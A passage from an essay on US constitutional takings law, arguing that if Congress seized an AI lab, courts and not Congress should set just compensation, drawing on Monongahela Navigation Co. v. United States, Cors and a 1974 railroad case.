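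Wheeler made a similar assumption about AIG, but only after hearing evidence, and Starr could have tried to prove that the company might have survived. In the $500 billion example, a law like Britain's would put every lab, however healthy, in the last row of the table.

The Constitution should stop Congress from deciding how much the owners of seized property are owed. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the government wanted to acquire a lock and dam on a Pennsylvania river. The company that had built them earned its money from tolls, and Congress ordered that the price exclude the value of the company's right to collect them. The Supreme Court held that Congress may decide which property the government takes but that courts decide what compensation is just. It required the government to pay for the right to collect tolls too.

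Telling a court to assume that a solvent lab had failed would be much like telling it to ignore the tolls. Congress would have more freedom if the lab had depended on emergency federal loans, because an instruction to leave out the value of that support might only repeat what the Supreme Court said in *Cors* about value that the government creates. But the second British assumption, that the company was already insolvent, would still prevent the owners from proving that the lab could have found money elsewhere.

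Congress could also appoint a valuer or set a formula for the first payment, as long as owners could sue for any shortfall. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that transferred bankrupt railroads' property to a new company in exchange for securities. It did so partly because the owners could sue in the Court of Claims, the Claims Court's predecessor, if the securities were worth too little. A lab's owners could make the same kind of claim if a statutory valuer awarded them nothing.
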